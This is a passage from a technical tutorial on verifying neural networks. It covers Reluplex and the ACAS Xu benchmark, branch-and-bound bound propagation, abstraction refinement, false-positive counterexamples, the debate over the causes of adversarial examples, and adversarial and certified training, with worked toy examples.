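Tighter bounds can make even this split unnecessary. The query requires h ≤ 0, so 4r₂ must be at least 1 + 0.5x. Since x is at least −1, r₂ must be at least 0.125. A unit with a positive output is active, so only the active case is left. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues often found that once they had split on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, such deductions determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

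Contradictions also help shorten the search. If a contradiction after eight nested splits follows from the fifth split alone, Reluplex undoes the last three together. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that also records the combination of cases that caused a contradiction, so that the search never tries that combination again.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks are the field's oldest benchmark. The system's developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. To replace it, they trained 45 small networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

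Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs:

- the distance ρ to the intruder, in feet
- the angle θ at which the intruder appears, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading ψ, relative to the aircraft's own
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", which lets the aircraft stay on course, and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The network recommends the action with the lowest score.

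Property 3 says that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". As constraints, with angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the precondition is

1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980, intruder's speed ≥ 960.

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and ψ ≥ 3.10 means that the two headings are within about 2.4 degrees of opposite. The postcondition is that the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. The query negates this by requiring that score to be less than or equal to each of the other four. Unlike the negation of local robustness, this negation is an "and" of four inequalities.

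The table gives the results that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, with total times for the queries that Reluplex solved.

| Property | Requirement | Networks and result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, slow intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2 | Distant, slow intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
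| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft: no "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
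| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | Nearby intruder, previous advisory "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 hours |

Together these answers took about ten days of computing, which was a large advance at the time. Katz and colleagues also gave eight simple satisfiable queries about two of the networks to five general-purpose solvers, with a four-hour limit per query. Two solvers answered none, two answered two, and one answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds.

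Reluplex can also check local robustness. At one reference input, it found adversarial examples for radii of 0.1, 0.075 and 0.05 and proved that none exist for 0.025. The search at 0.05 took 24 seconds and the proof at 0.025 took about ten minutes. The largest safe radius at that input is therefore between 0.025 and 0.05, and further queries could narrow this range.

The benchmark has since become easy for the best tools. In the 2026 verification competition, it consisted of 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds each, or about six hours in total. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers solved all 186, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47. One of them was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. All these results concern the networks' advice for single situations and do not show whether two aircraft actually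 avoid each other.

### Branch and bound

α,β-CROWN, the competition's overall winner in 2026, computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, whereas Reluplex looks for an assignment. A bound above zero proves the property. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU, meaning one that could still be active or inactive, splits the region into the two cases and computes a new bound for each. This procedure is called branch and bound.

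Interval arithmetic gives the crudest bounds. Take the small network with ε = 0.8, for which the property is true:

| Region | r₁ | r₂ | Lower bound on h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 ≤ x ≤ 0.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.1 − 1.2 = −0.6 | undecided |
| second unit inactive, x ≤ 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | proved |
| second unit active, x ≥ 0.5 | 1.5 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.75 − 1.2 = 0.05 | proved |

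The first bound is too low because it combines the smallest r₁ with the largest r₂, which occur at opposite ends of the interval. After one split, the bounds are tight enough to prove the property.

Linear bound propagation avoids much of this waste by keeping track of how each value depends on the input. It encloses an unstable ReLU between straight lines. For a sum s between l and u, the output r can never lie above the line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph:

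r ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l).

Together with r ≥ 0 and r ≥ s, this line forms a triangle around the graph. For ε = 0.8, the second unit has l = −1.3 and u = 0.3, so r₂ ≤ 0.1875·(x + 0.8). Substituting this into the margin gives

h ≥ 1 + 0.5x − 0.75·(x + 0.8) = 0.4 − 0.25x.

The right-hand side is lowest at x = 0.8, where it equals 0.2. This proves the property without any split. For ε = 1, the same calculation gives h ≥ −0.5x, which is lowest at x = 1, where it equals −0.5. Running the real network at x = 1 also gives −0.5, so the point where the bound is lowest is a counterexample.

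In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the two kinds of adjustable numbers that give α,β-CROWN its name. Both are easiest to see when the verifier bounds the small network's margin from above. On the interval from −1 to 1, the margin's true maximum is 1.25, at x = 0.5.

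An upper bound on h requires a lower bound on r₂, and any line r₂ ≥ α·s₂ with α between 0 and 1 is valid. It gives

h ≤ 1 + 0.5x − 4α·(x − 0.5).

With α = 0, the right-hand side goes up to 1.5, and with α = 1 it goes up to 6.5. With α = 1/8, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 1.25, the exact maximum. The verifier uses gradient ascent to search for values of α that tighten the bound, much as an attack searches for adversarial inputs. If the search stops early, the bound is looser but still correct.

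The second number, β, deals with splits. Suppose the verifier has split on the second unit and is looking at the active case, where h = 3 − 3.5x and x is at least 0.5. Ordinary bound propagation cannot use the condition x ≥ 0.5 and still considers x = −1, which gives a bound of 6.5. Adding β·(x − 0.5) to the margin solves the problem. This term is never negative in the active case, so for any β ≥ 0

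h ≤ 3 − 3.5x + β·(x − 0.5).

With β = 3.5, the terms in x cancel again and the bound is 1.25. A verifier could shorten the interval when there is only one input, as in the table above, but with thousands of inputs, the condition from a split usually involves many of them at once and can't be written as a separate range for each input.

Earlier verifiers handled splits by solving a linear program for every case, which is precise but hard to speed up on graphics processors. Wang and colleagues tested both approaches on 100 robustness queries for a CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of one hour each. A verifier based on linear programs took 2,368 seconds per query on average and timed out on 36 percent. α,β-CROWN's method examined about 200 times as many cases, but because each bound takes little computation, it averaged 118 seconds and timed out on 3 percent.

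Branch and bound is complete if the verifier can solve the cases that remain after it has split on every unstable ReLU. On hard queries, the verifier usually runs out of time first. The lower bounds it has computed by then are still valid, so a verifier that stops early can report how far below zero the margin might go.

### Spurious counterexamples and refinement

The case split and the mixed-integer program describe the network exactly, so each satisfying assignment corresponds to an actual input, apart from rounding errors. Approximations can produce assignments that no input matches. For the small network with ε = 1, interval arithmetic gives the lower bound h ≥ −1.5 by combining r₁ = 0 with r₂ = 0.5. But r₁ = 0 requires x = −1 and r₂ = 0.5 requires x = 1, so no input produces both.

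A candidate like this has to be replayed, which means running the real network on its input. The interval calculation doesn't tie the two values to any particular x, so the tool has to choose one for the replay. At x = 0, the real margin is 1 and the counterexample is spurious. At x = 1, the violation is real, but the margin is −0.5 instead of the predicted −1.5. The replay's result depends only on the input, so a poor approximation can still lead to a real failure. With ε = 0.8, there is no real failure, so every candidate is spurious.

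A spurious counterexample says nothing about whether the property holds, but it shows where the approximation is too loose. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, makes use of this. It was already a common technique for checking ordinary hardware and software, and *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) sets out the version for networks:

1. Build a simpler, abstract network that fails whenever the original does, and possibly on other inputs too.
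2. Give the abstract network to a verifier. If the answer is UNSAT, the original network also satisfies the property.
3. If the answer is SAT, replay the counterexample on the original network. If the original fails too, the counterexample is real.
4. If the original does not fail, use the spurious counterexample to make the abstract network more precise, and return to step 2.

Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 verifier replaced smooth activation functions with piecewise linear approximations and refined the approximations after each spurious counterexample. According to Katz and colleagues, it could handle at most 20 hidden units.

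Later methods make the network smaller by merging units. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* first sorts hidden units by their effect on the output, splitting those with mixed effects, and then merges pairs of the same type. Suppose the original network has three hidden units and the margin

g(x) = 0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.8).

The last two units both lower the margin, and the final unit's output never exceeds the other's. Replacing both with the single unit −4·ReLU(x − 0.5) therefore cannot raise the margin. The result is the small network used throughout, which is now an abstraction of the larger one.

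A verifier finds the counterexample x = 1 for the small network, where h = −0.5. The original network gives g(1) = 0.5 + 1 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the counterexample is spurious. To decide which merged unit to separate, *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) compares the value of each original unit on the spurious counterexample with that of the merged unit that replaced it, taking the weights into account. Here the merged unit outputs 0.5, while the original two output 0.5 and 0.2. The second original unit accounts for the whole error, so the method separates it. This restores the original network, whose margin is positive throughout the interval, and the verifier proves the property.

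In this tiny example, refinement undoes all the savings. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that the procedure always ends, because enough refinement restores the original network, but is useful only if it finds an answer before then. On large networks, it often does. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) reports that in tests on ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10, refinement reduced the running time of two exact verifiers by up to 86.3 and 78.0 percent and let them solve more problems.

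### Attacks inside verifiers

A verifier may find a counterexample without solving the query's constraints, and the counterexample alone doesn't show which method found it. Because attacks are faster than proofs, many verifiers try an attack before they start on the query itself. According to developers' descriptions for the 2026 competition, n2v includes a search based on PGD, and Agate runs an attack in parallel with its proof search. NNV first tests a fixed number of sample inputs, without using gradients.

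The competition results suggest how many violations a verifier could find this way. One entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then tries bound propagation without splitting. Bound propagation can only produce proofs, so every violation SuperSimple reports comes from PGD. In the competition's main track it found 1,007 violations, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. It fell much further behind on proofs, with 544 to α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

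Attacks miss some failures that a full search finds. SuperSimple found counterexamples for 38 of the 47 violated ACAS Xu queries. The three verifiers that solved the whole benchmark found them for all 47.

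## What each kind of failing input tells a developer

If a developer replays a failing input and the real network breaks the property, the property is false, whether an attack or a verifier found the input. For the small network with ε = 1, PGD started from 0.6 and the linear bound calculation both lead to x = 1, where the margin is −0.5.

*CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used this to speed up abstraction refinement. The program first runs PGD on the simplified network and calls the slower verifier only if PGD finds nothing. It then replays each candidate on the original network, whichever tool found it. The program solved 62 of 90 queries about the ACAS Xu networks within the time limit, compared with 41 for the same method without PGD. For the queries both versions solved, the average time fell from 3,584 to 2,076 seconds.

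### What depends on the search method

The search method does affect which failures a developer finds and how much computation this takes.

| | Gradient attack | Verifier with a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per input | Tens to thousands of passes through the network | From under a second to hours, with no useful limit in the worst case |
| Network size | Any network with usable or approximable gradients | Mostly small networks, or larger ones trained to be easy to verify |
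| Properties | Any whose violation can be expressed as a number to minimise | Any that can be written as constraints the solver accepts |
| Distance from the reference input | An upper limit on the smallest distance | The provably smallest distance, if the solver finishes |
| Severity | Often the lowest margin the attack can reach | Often a margin near zero, unless the query asks for the lowest |
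| Nothing found | The property may still be false | UNSAT proves the property, but a timeout leaves it open |

Attacks can test properties other than local robustness. For example, Property 3 of ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" not be the lowest-scoring action. An attack can search for a violation by minimising that action's score minus the lowest of the other four scores, and it has found one once the difference reaches zero.

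Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given radius. Unless P = NP, an attack that always finishes quickly must therefore miss some adversarial examples, and a verifier that never misses any must sometimes take extremely long.

### How close attacks come to the nearest failure

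Researchers can measure how far an attack falls short only if they know the true minimum distance to an adversarial example. Carlini, Katz and colleagues computed it in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) for a small MNIST classifier with 24 neurons in each hidden layer and 97 percent accuracy. They tried to make the classifier mistake each of ten images for each of the nine wrong digits, which gave 90 cases. In each case, they used the Carlini–Wagner attack to find a first adversarial example. They then used Reluplex to search for closer ones, repeatedly halving the range of possible distances until they knew the minimum to within 0.001.

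They repeated this for a second network that had undergone adversarial training, in which an attack keeps generating new training inputs against the network as it learns. They measured distance in two ways, as the largest change to any pixel and as the sum of all the changes. The table covers only the cases in which Reluplex finished.

| Network and distance | Cases finished | Attack's average distance | Proven average minimum | Average gap |
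|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, largest change | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, largest change | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Standard, sum of changes | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, sum of changes | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Carlini and colleagues disregarded the third row because so few cases finished. When distance was measured by the largest change to any pixel, the attack's adversarial examples were on average about 12 percent farther away than the nearest ones. In many cases, however, the nearest example was 30 or 40 percent closer than the attack's. The attack had settled in a local minimum, like PGD at x = −1 on the small network. After a small step towards the nearest example, gradient descent could find it, but random steps hardly helped. If the attack did badly for one wrong digit, it often did badly for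 others too.

Carlini and colleagues used the same data to test a defence without relying on any attack. In the 35 cases where Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest adversarial example from 0.039 to 0.165, or 4.2-fold. No future attack can overturn this result, because it covers every possible input around the tested images. It was the first such proof for a defence that its designers had tested only with attacks. However, training reduced this distance in 7 of the 35 cases, by 12.8 percent on average.

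The 35 cases were also not typical. On the standard network, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the cases that Reluplex finished but 0.063 in all 90, so the solver mostly finished where the network was easiest to fool. Judging by the attack's distances across all 90 cases, the improvement appears to be about 3.5-fold, but this figure is unproven.

Six years later, Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison, with about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained nine small networks on each dataset, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and took the closest adversarial example found by any of seven methods, including PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack and random noise. The distances from the original images were on average 4.09 percent above the exact minimum for MNIST and 2.21 percent for CIFAR-10. A faster version of the attacks did about as well in eight hours on one desktop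 computer, while the main experiment, with its exact solver, took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

The attacks' errors were also consistent enough for a linear formula to predict the true distance closely from the attack's distance. A developer can therefore use a good set of attacks to estimate how robust a small network is. But these averages exclude the 12 percent of MNIST cases and 16 percent of CIFAR-10 cases for which the solver did not find the exact minimum.

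When a property sets a fixed radius, even a small error in distance matters, because the nearest failure may lie just inside that radius. Tjeng and colleagues counted how often PGD missed such failures on 10,000 MNIST test images. The networks below have the same architecture, but each was trained for its own radius. All figures are percentages of the test images.

| ε | Misclassified without any change | PGD finds a failure | A failure exists | Missed by PGD |
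|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89 | 4.11 | 4.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 4.23 | 9.54 | 10.68 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 11.40 | 22.70 | 25.79 | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 26.13 | 39.22 | 48.98 | 9.76 |

PGD missed failures for 27 images at ε = 0.1 and for 976 at ε = 0.4. The first column overstates PGD's success because it includes images that the network already gets wrong, which need no attack. Among correctly classified images with an adversarial example, PGD missed 11 percent at ε = 0.1 and 43 percent at ε = 0.4. The solver found a failure for every image on which PGD had found one.

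When Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD from one random starting point per image, its success rate fell sharply as the distance to the nearest adversarial example approached ε. This can be explained with the small network, where the nearest failure is at 6/7 and PGD succeeds only from starting points above 0.5. Those points make up 37.5 percent of the allowed interval for ε = 2, 25 percent for ε = 1 and only about 21 percent when ε is barely above 6/7. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside the radius, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

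### From a failing input to its cause

A counterexample shows that something is wrong, but the fault may lie in the network, the property or the encoding. A developer can narrow it down in four steps:

1. **Replay the input.** The developer checks that the input lies in the allowed region and runs the deployed network on it, with the same preprocessing as in normal use. If the network passes, the violation may come from a loose approximation, a rounding error or a mistake in the query. A bug in the verifier is also possible.
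2. **Decide what is at fault.** If the network's answer is wrong for this input, the network is at fault. If a knowledgeable person would accept the answer, the property is too strict or describes the wrong inputs. If the query does not express the property at all, as when someone forgets to negate it, the encoding is at fault.
3. **Find out how far the failure extends.** One input could be an isolated point or part of a large region.
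4. **Group the failures.** Several counterexamples may share a feature that suggests a common cause.

A verifier can help with the third step. Suppose the developer knows only that the small network fails at x = 1. A query for a failure between −1 and 0.85 returns UNSAT, so no input in that range fails. The developer can then reverse the output condition and search for an input between 0.86 and 1 with a positive margin. This query also returns UNSAT, which proves that every input in that range fails. The edge of the failure region must therefore lie between 0.85 and 0.86. In a network with thousands of inputs, failure regions can have complicated shapes, and sampling around the counterexample may be the only practical way to estimate their size.

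A developer can't tell the size of a failure region from the margin. The altered network from the first section, with a hidden spike at −0.25, has two failures. At the spike the margin falls to −1.125, but the network fails only on a strip about 0.011 wide. At the right-hand end the margin never falls below −0.5, but the failure region is about 0.143 across, nearly 13 times as wide. A developer who ranked the two by margin would begin with the spike, although random inputs would hit the other failure far more often.

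### When the property is at fault

Local robustness assumes that every input within the radius belongs to the same class as the reference input, which may not be true. Suppose an expert finds that the small network's inputs above 0.9 really belong to class B. The counterexample x = 1 still violates the robustness property, but the network classifies it correctly. The developer should reduce the radius to 0.9 and run the query again. The new query still returns a counterexample between 6/7 and 0.9, where the network really is wrong, so one false alarm does not show that the network is robust.

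If the radius is too large, the properties can contradict each other. With ε = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, a uniform mid-grey image lies within the allowed region of every picture. Local robustness would then require the network to classify this image as both a 3 and an 8.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often such false alarms occur. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 random images from each dataset. Each pixel could change by up to 0.03, or by up to 0.05 in some MNIST runs. One counterexample started from a 0 that already looked somewhat like a 6. The network classified the altered image as a 6, but a person would accept either answer.

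The runs produced thousands of counterexamples, too many to check by hand, so Afzal and colleagues replaced the human expert with a panel of other classifiers, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10. They accepted a label if about 30 percent of the panel chose it, and counted a counterexample as a false positive if the tested network's answer was one of the accepted labels.

By this standard, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7 percent) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4 percent) were false positives. Afzal and colleagues report 6.9 and 1.95 percent, but those rates match only the first network in each group, at ε = 0.03.

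They also checked the counterexamples for these two networks by hand. For the MNIST network, 79 of 695 were false positives, or 11.4 percent. (The paper gives 12.86 percent, which does not match its counts.) The panel had identified only 35 of the 79, and had wrongly labelled 13 real errors as false positives. For the CIFAR-10 network, 35 of 615 were false positives. Most counterexamples were therefore real errors by human standards too, but the panel was a poor substitute for human checking in doubtful cases.

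Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property so that the network could give any answer the panel accepted for the original image. On the same MNIST network, α,β-CROWN now proved the property for 13 more images, and only 22 of the remaining 682 counterexamples (3.2 percent) were false positives. However, the verifier no longer reports a real error if the panel accepts the wrong label.

### Grouping failures

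The true answer for a generated scene is rarely in doubt, because the generator's settings determine what the picture contains. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) used a scene generator to debug a network that detects cars in road scenes. The generator places up to three cars on one of 35 backgrounds and varies their positions and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The researchers sampled these settings, without using gradients or a solver, and kept the pictures on which the detector did badly.

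Dreossi and colleagues recorded a detector's failures in an error table, with one row per picture and one column per feature, such as the car model, the type of road or the brightness. For features without a natural order, they counted which combinations occurred most often. For numerical features, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. In one table of 500 failures, 13 showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads.

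This is better treated as a hypothesis than a diagnosis. Thirteen pictures are 2.6 percent of the table, and without the successes a developer can't tell how often the detector fails on such scenes. A developer could generate many more such scenes and compare the detector's failure rate on them with its failure rate on other scenes.

Dreossi and colleagues ran a broader test of this kind. They restricted the generator to features that an error table had singled out, and 10,000 attempts produced 329 failures, compared with 103 from uniform random sampling. However, a method that spreads its samples evenly over all the settings produced 287 without using the table, so much of the gain was possible without any diagnosis.

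The failures were also useful as training data. The original detector was trained on 1,500 generated pictures. On ordinary test pictures, its precision (the share of reported cars that are real) and recall (the share of real cars that it reports) were both about 98 percent. On a separate set of counterexamples, its precision was 64 percent and its recall 76 percent.

| Change to the training data | Precision on counterexamples | Recall on counterexamples |
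|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 76% |
| Cropping, flipping and blurring half of the pictures | 70% | 81% |
| 750 counterexamples from evenly spread sampling | 80% | 88% |
| 250 counterexamples chosen with the error table | 77% | 88% |

The second row is the fairest baseline because the original detector had got the test pictures wrong, so almost any retrained detector would look better than the original on them. Counterexamples still helped more than ordinary augmentation, and using the error table gave nearly the same result with a third as many pictures.

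Repeating the process made failures harder to find. The first round of counterexamples took about 6 hours to generate, the second 14 and the third 26, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They call this growing difficulty an informal measure of assurance. This measure has the same weakness as a search that finds no failures, because the generator can find only the kinds of failure its settings allow.

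Later rounds also undid some of the earlier progress. On the held-out counterexamples from the first round, the best detector after two rounds of retraining had a precision of 86 percent, while none of the four detectors from the third round exceeded 84 percent. A developer should therefore keep old counterexamples as permanent tests. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) automates error tables and this kind of retraining.

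### Bugs or features

Error tables describe failures in terms that people understand, but the changes in adversarial examples often look like noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that this apparent noise contains information about the classes. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, because the sign of f(x) then tends to match the label. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns both kinds.

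Their main experiment used images whose labels look wrong. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a new class, changed the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A picture that still looks like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

If the changes had been meaningless, the new network's accuracy should have been no better than chance, which is 10 percent. It reached 63.3 percent when the new classes were random and 43.7 percent when a fixed rule assigned them, for example by always changing "dog" to "cat". Normal training gave 95.3 percent.

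This argument affects where a developer should look for the fault. If an adversarial example exploits a pattern that really predicts the class, the network has learned what its training rewarded, and other networks trained on similar data will probably learn the same pattern. Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool another.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) explains part of the result differently. The small changes may also add faint traces of robust features, such as visible cat-like shapes, from which the new network could learn. Goh attributed at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy to this leakage in the experiment with random classes. Leakage is a less plausible explanation for the experiment with the fixed rule, where the robust features of a dog picture consistently accompany the label "cat". Those features should teach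 the network to misclassify dogs, yet it still scored well above chance.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not reflect any useful pattern in the data. They do not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples. A developer could use transfer as a rough test. If a failing input also fools independently trained networks, the data or the training objective is a likely cause. If it fools only one network, the fault may be specific to that network's weights.

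*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later objected to calling non-robust features "useful". It compares robust and non-robust features in supervised classification and in three other kinds of training, including contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as related. Each kind of feature's score is its worst result across the four. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. On the supervised task alone, the scores from Ilyas and colleagues' work were 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for non-robust ones. Non-robust features therefore predict labels, but much of their usefulness seems limited to supervised classification.

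Gorton and Lewis (2025) note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that researchers still do not agree on what causes adversarial examples. They suspect superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so that the features overlap and activating one slightly activates others. An attacker can combine many of these small activations to change the network's answer. In toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units, more superposition generally made the network easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only indirectly, because they could not control the amount of superposition.

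## Retraining on adversarial examples and on proven bounds

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training and trains it to give the right answers for the altered inputs. Certified training computes a bound on how badly the network could perform anywhere in the allowed region, then changes the weights to improve that bound, so it does not need any failing inputs.

### Adversarial training

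Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the average of the worst loss near each example instead:

min over θ of the average over all examples (x₀, c) of [ max over ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε of L(x; θ) ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the developer's. Solving the attacker's problem exactly takes far too long to do millions of times during training, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. One training step goes as follows:

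1. Pick a small batch of training examples.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD from a random starting point near each example.
3. Compute the loss for the altered inputs, using the original labels.
4. Keep the altered inputs fixed and change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

Each update changes the weights, so the next update needs new altered inputs. With ten PGD steps, an update takes eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. If PGD has found the worst input and no other input ties with it, the gradient in step 4 is also the gradient of the worst-case loss.

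To see this on the small network, suppose that training can change only the weight 4 that multiplies the second hidden unit. Call this weight w. The margin is then

h(x) = 0.5 + 0.5·ReLU(x + 1) − w·ReLU(x − 0.5),

which equals 1.5 − 0.5w at x = 1. The robustness property for ε = 1 holds once w is below 3.

If PGD finds x = 1, the loss there is log(1 + e^0.5) = 0.974, and its slope with respect to w is 0.311. With a learning rate of 1, the first update lowers w from 4 to 3.69. Three more updates lower it to 3.40, 3.12 and then 2.86, and the property is now true.

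If PGD starts from 0, it ends at x = −1, where the loss is only 0.474. The second hidden unit outputs zero there, so w doesn't affect the loss and the update leaves w at 4. With random starting points, PGD reaches x = 1 a quarter of the time, so the four useful updates take 16 attempts on average.

The loss that an attack finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the altered input is one of the allowed inputs. Here the lower bound is 0.474 and the worst-case loss is 0.974. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that reducing a lower bound does not guarantee that the worst-case loss falls.

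Adversarial training works well against known attacks. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network still classifies about 44 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under later, stronger attacks, and newer networks do considerably better. Exact verification has also confirmed that adversarial training helps on a very small MNIST network.

### When the network adapts to the attack

Because training with PGD requires so much computation, researchers have tried the single-step attack FGSM instead. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes the main danger, catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate against FGSM but its accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to about zero.

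De Palma and colleagues reproduced this with an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs (passes through the training data). At ε = 8/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks collapsed roughly halfway through training, while accuracy against FGSM on the training images jumped. A developer who tested only with FGSM would have thought that training was going well. At ε = 24/255, accuracy under multi-step attacks had reached zero by the third epoch.

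FGSM normally lands on a corner of the allowed region, so training on its examples doesn't cover the inside. For example, in the version of the small network with a hidden spike at −0.25, FGSM with ε = 1 jumps from x = 0 to −1, where the spike has no effect, so FGSM training does nothing to remove the spike. FGSM also relies on the loss being nearly linear between x₀ and the corner, and researchers have found that catastrophic overfitting is strongly linked to this linearity breaking down.

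One remedy that takes little computation is to start FGSM from a random point in the allowed region and use a step of 1.25ε. N-FGSM draws the starting point from a region twice as wide and skips the projection afterwards. It works at larger radii, but De Palma and colleagues note that it too eventually collapses. Penalties that keep the network locally linear help further but require more computation.

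Training with a multi-step attack has a milder problem called robust overfitting. The network keeps improving against attacks on its training images, but its accuracy under attack on new images falls. A developer can detect both kinds of overfitting by regularly testing the network on held-out images with a stronger attack than the one used in training.

### Training on a proven bound

Certified training replaces the attack's loss with an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A verifier first computes a lower bound h_low on the margin over the whole allowed region. With two classes, the loss falls as the margin rises, so no allowed input can have a loss above

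L_ver = log(1 + e^(−h_low)).

With more classes, the verifier bounds how far the correct class's score exceeds each of the others, and the cross-entropy loss is computed from these bounds. In either case, a low L_ver guarantees a low loss for every allowed input.

The bound must be quick to compute, because every training step needs a new one for each example. It must also have a usable gradient with respect to the weights. The leading methods use interval arithmetic, which is called interval bound propagation (IBP) when used this way.

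For one affine layer, meaning weighted sums plus biases, suppose that each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Let mᵢ = (lᵢ + uᵢ)/2 be the midpoint and dᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ)/2 half the width. A unit computes z = Σwᵢxᵢ + b. Each term wᵢxᵢ can differ from wᵢmᵢ by at most |wᵢ|dᵢ in either direction. The sum is highest when every term is at its highest and lowest when every term is at its lowest, which gives

Σwᵢmᵢ + b − Σ|wᵢ|dᵢ ≤ z ≤ Σwᵢmᵢ + b + Σ|wᵢ|dᵢ.

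ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so if z lies between l and u, ReLU(z) lies between ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). These values bound the next layer's inputs, and the procedure repeats.

For the small network with ε = 1, the input has midpoint 0 and half-width 1. The first unit's sum is 1 ± 1, so its output lies between 0 and 2. The second unit's sum is −0.5 ± 1, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest possible margin by this calculation is

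h_low = 0.5 + 0.5·0 − w·0.5 = 0.5 − 0.5w.

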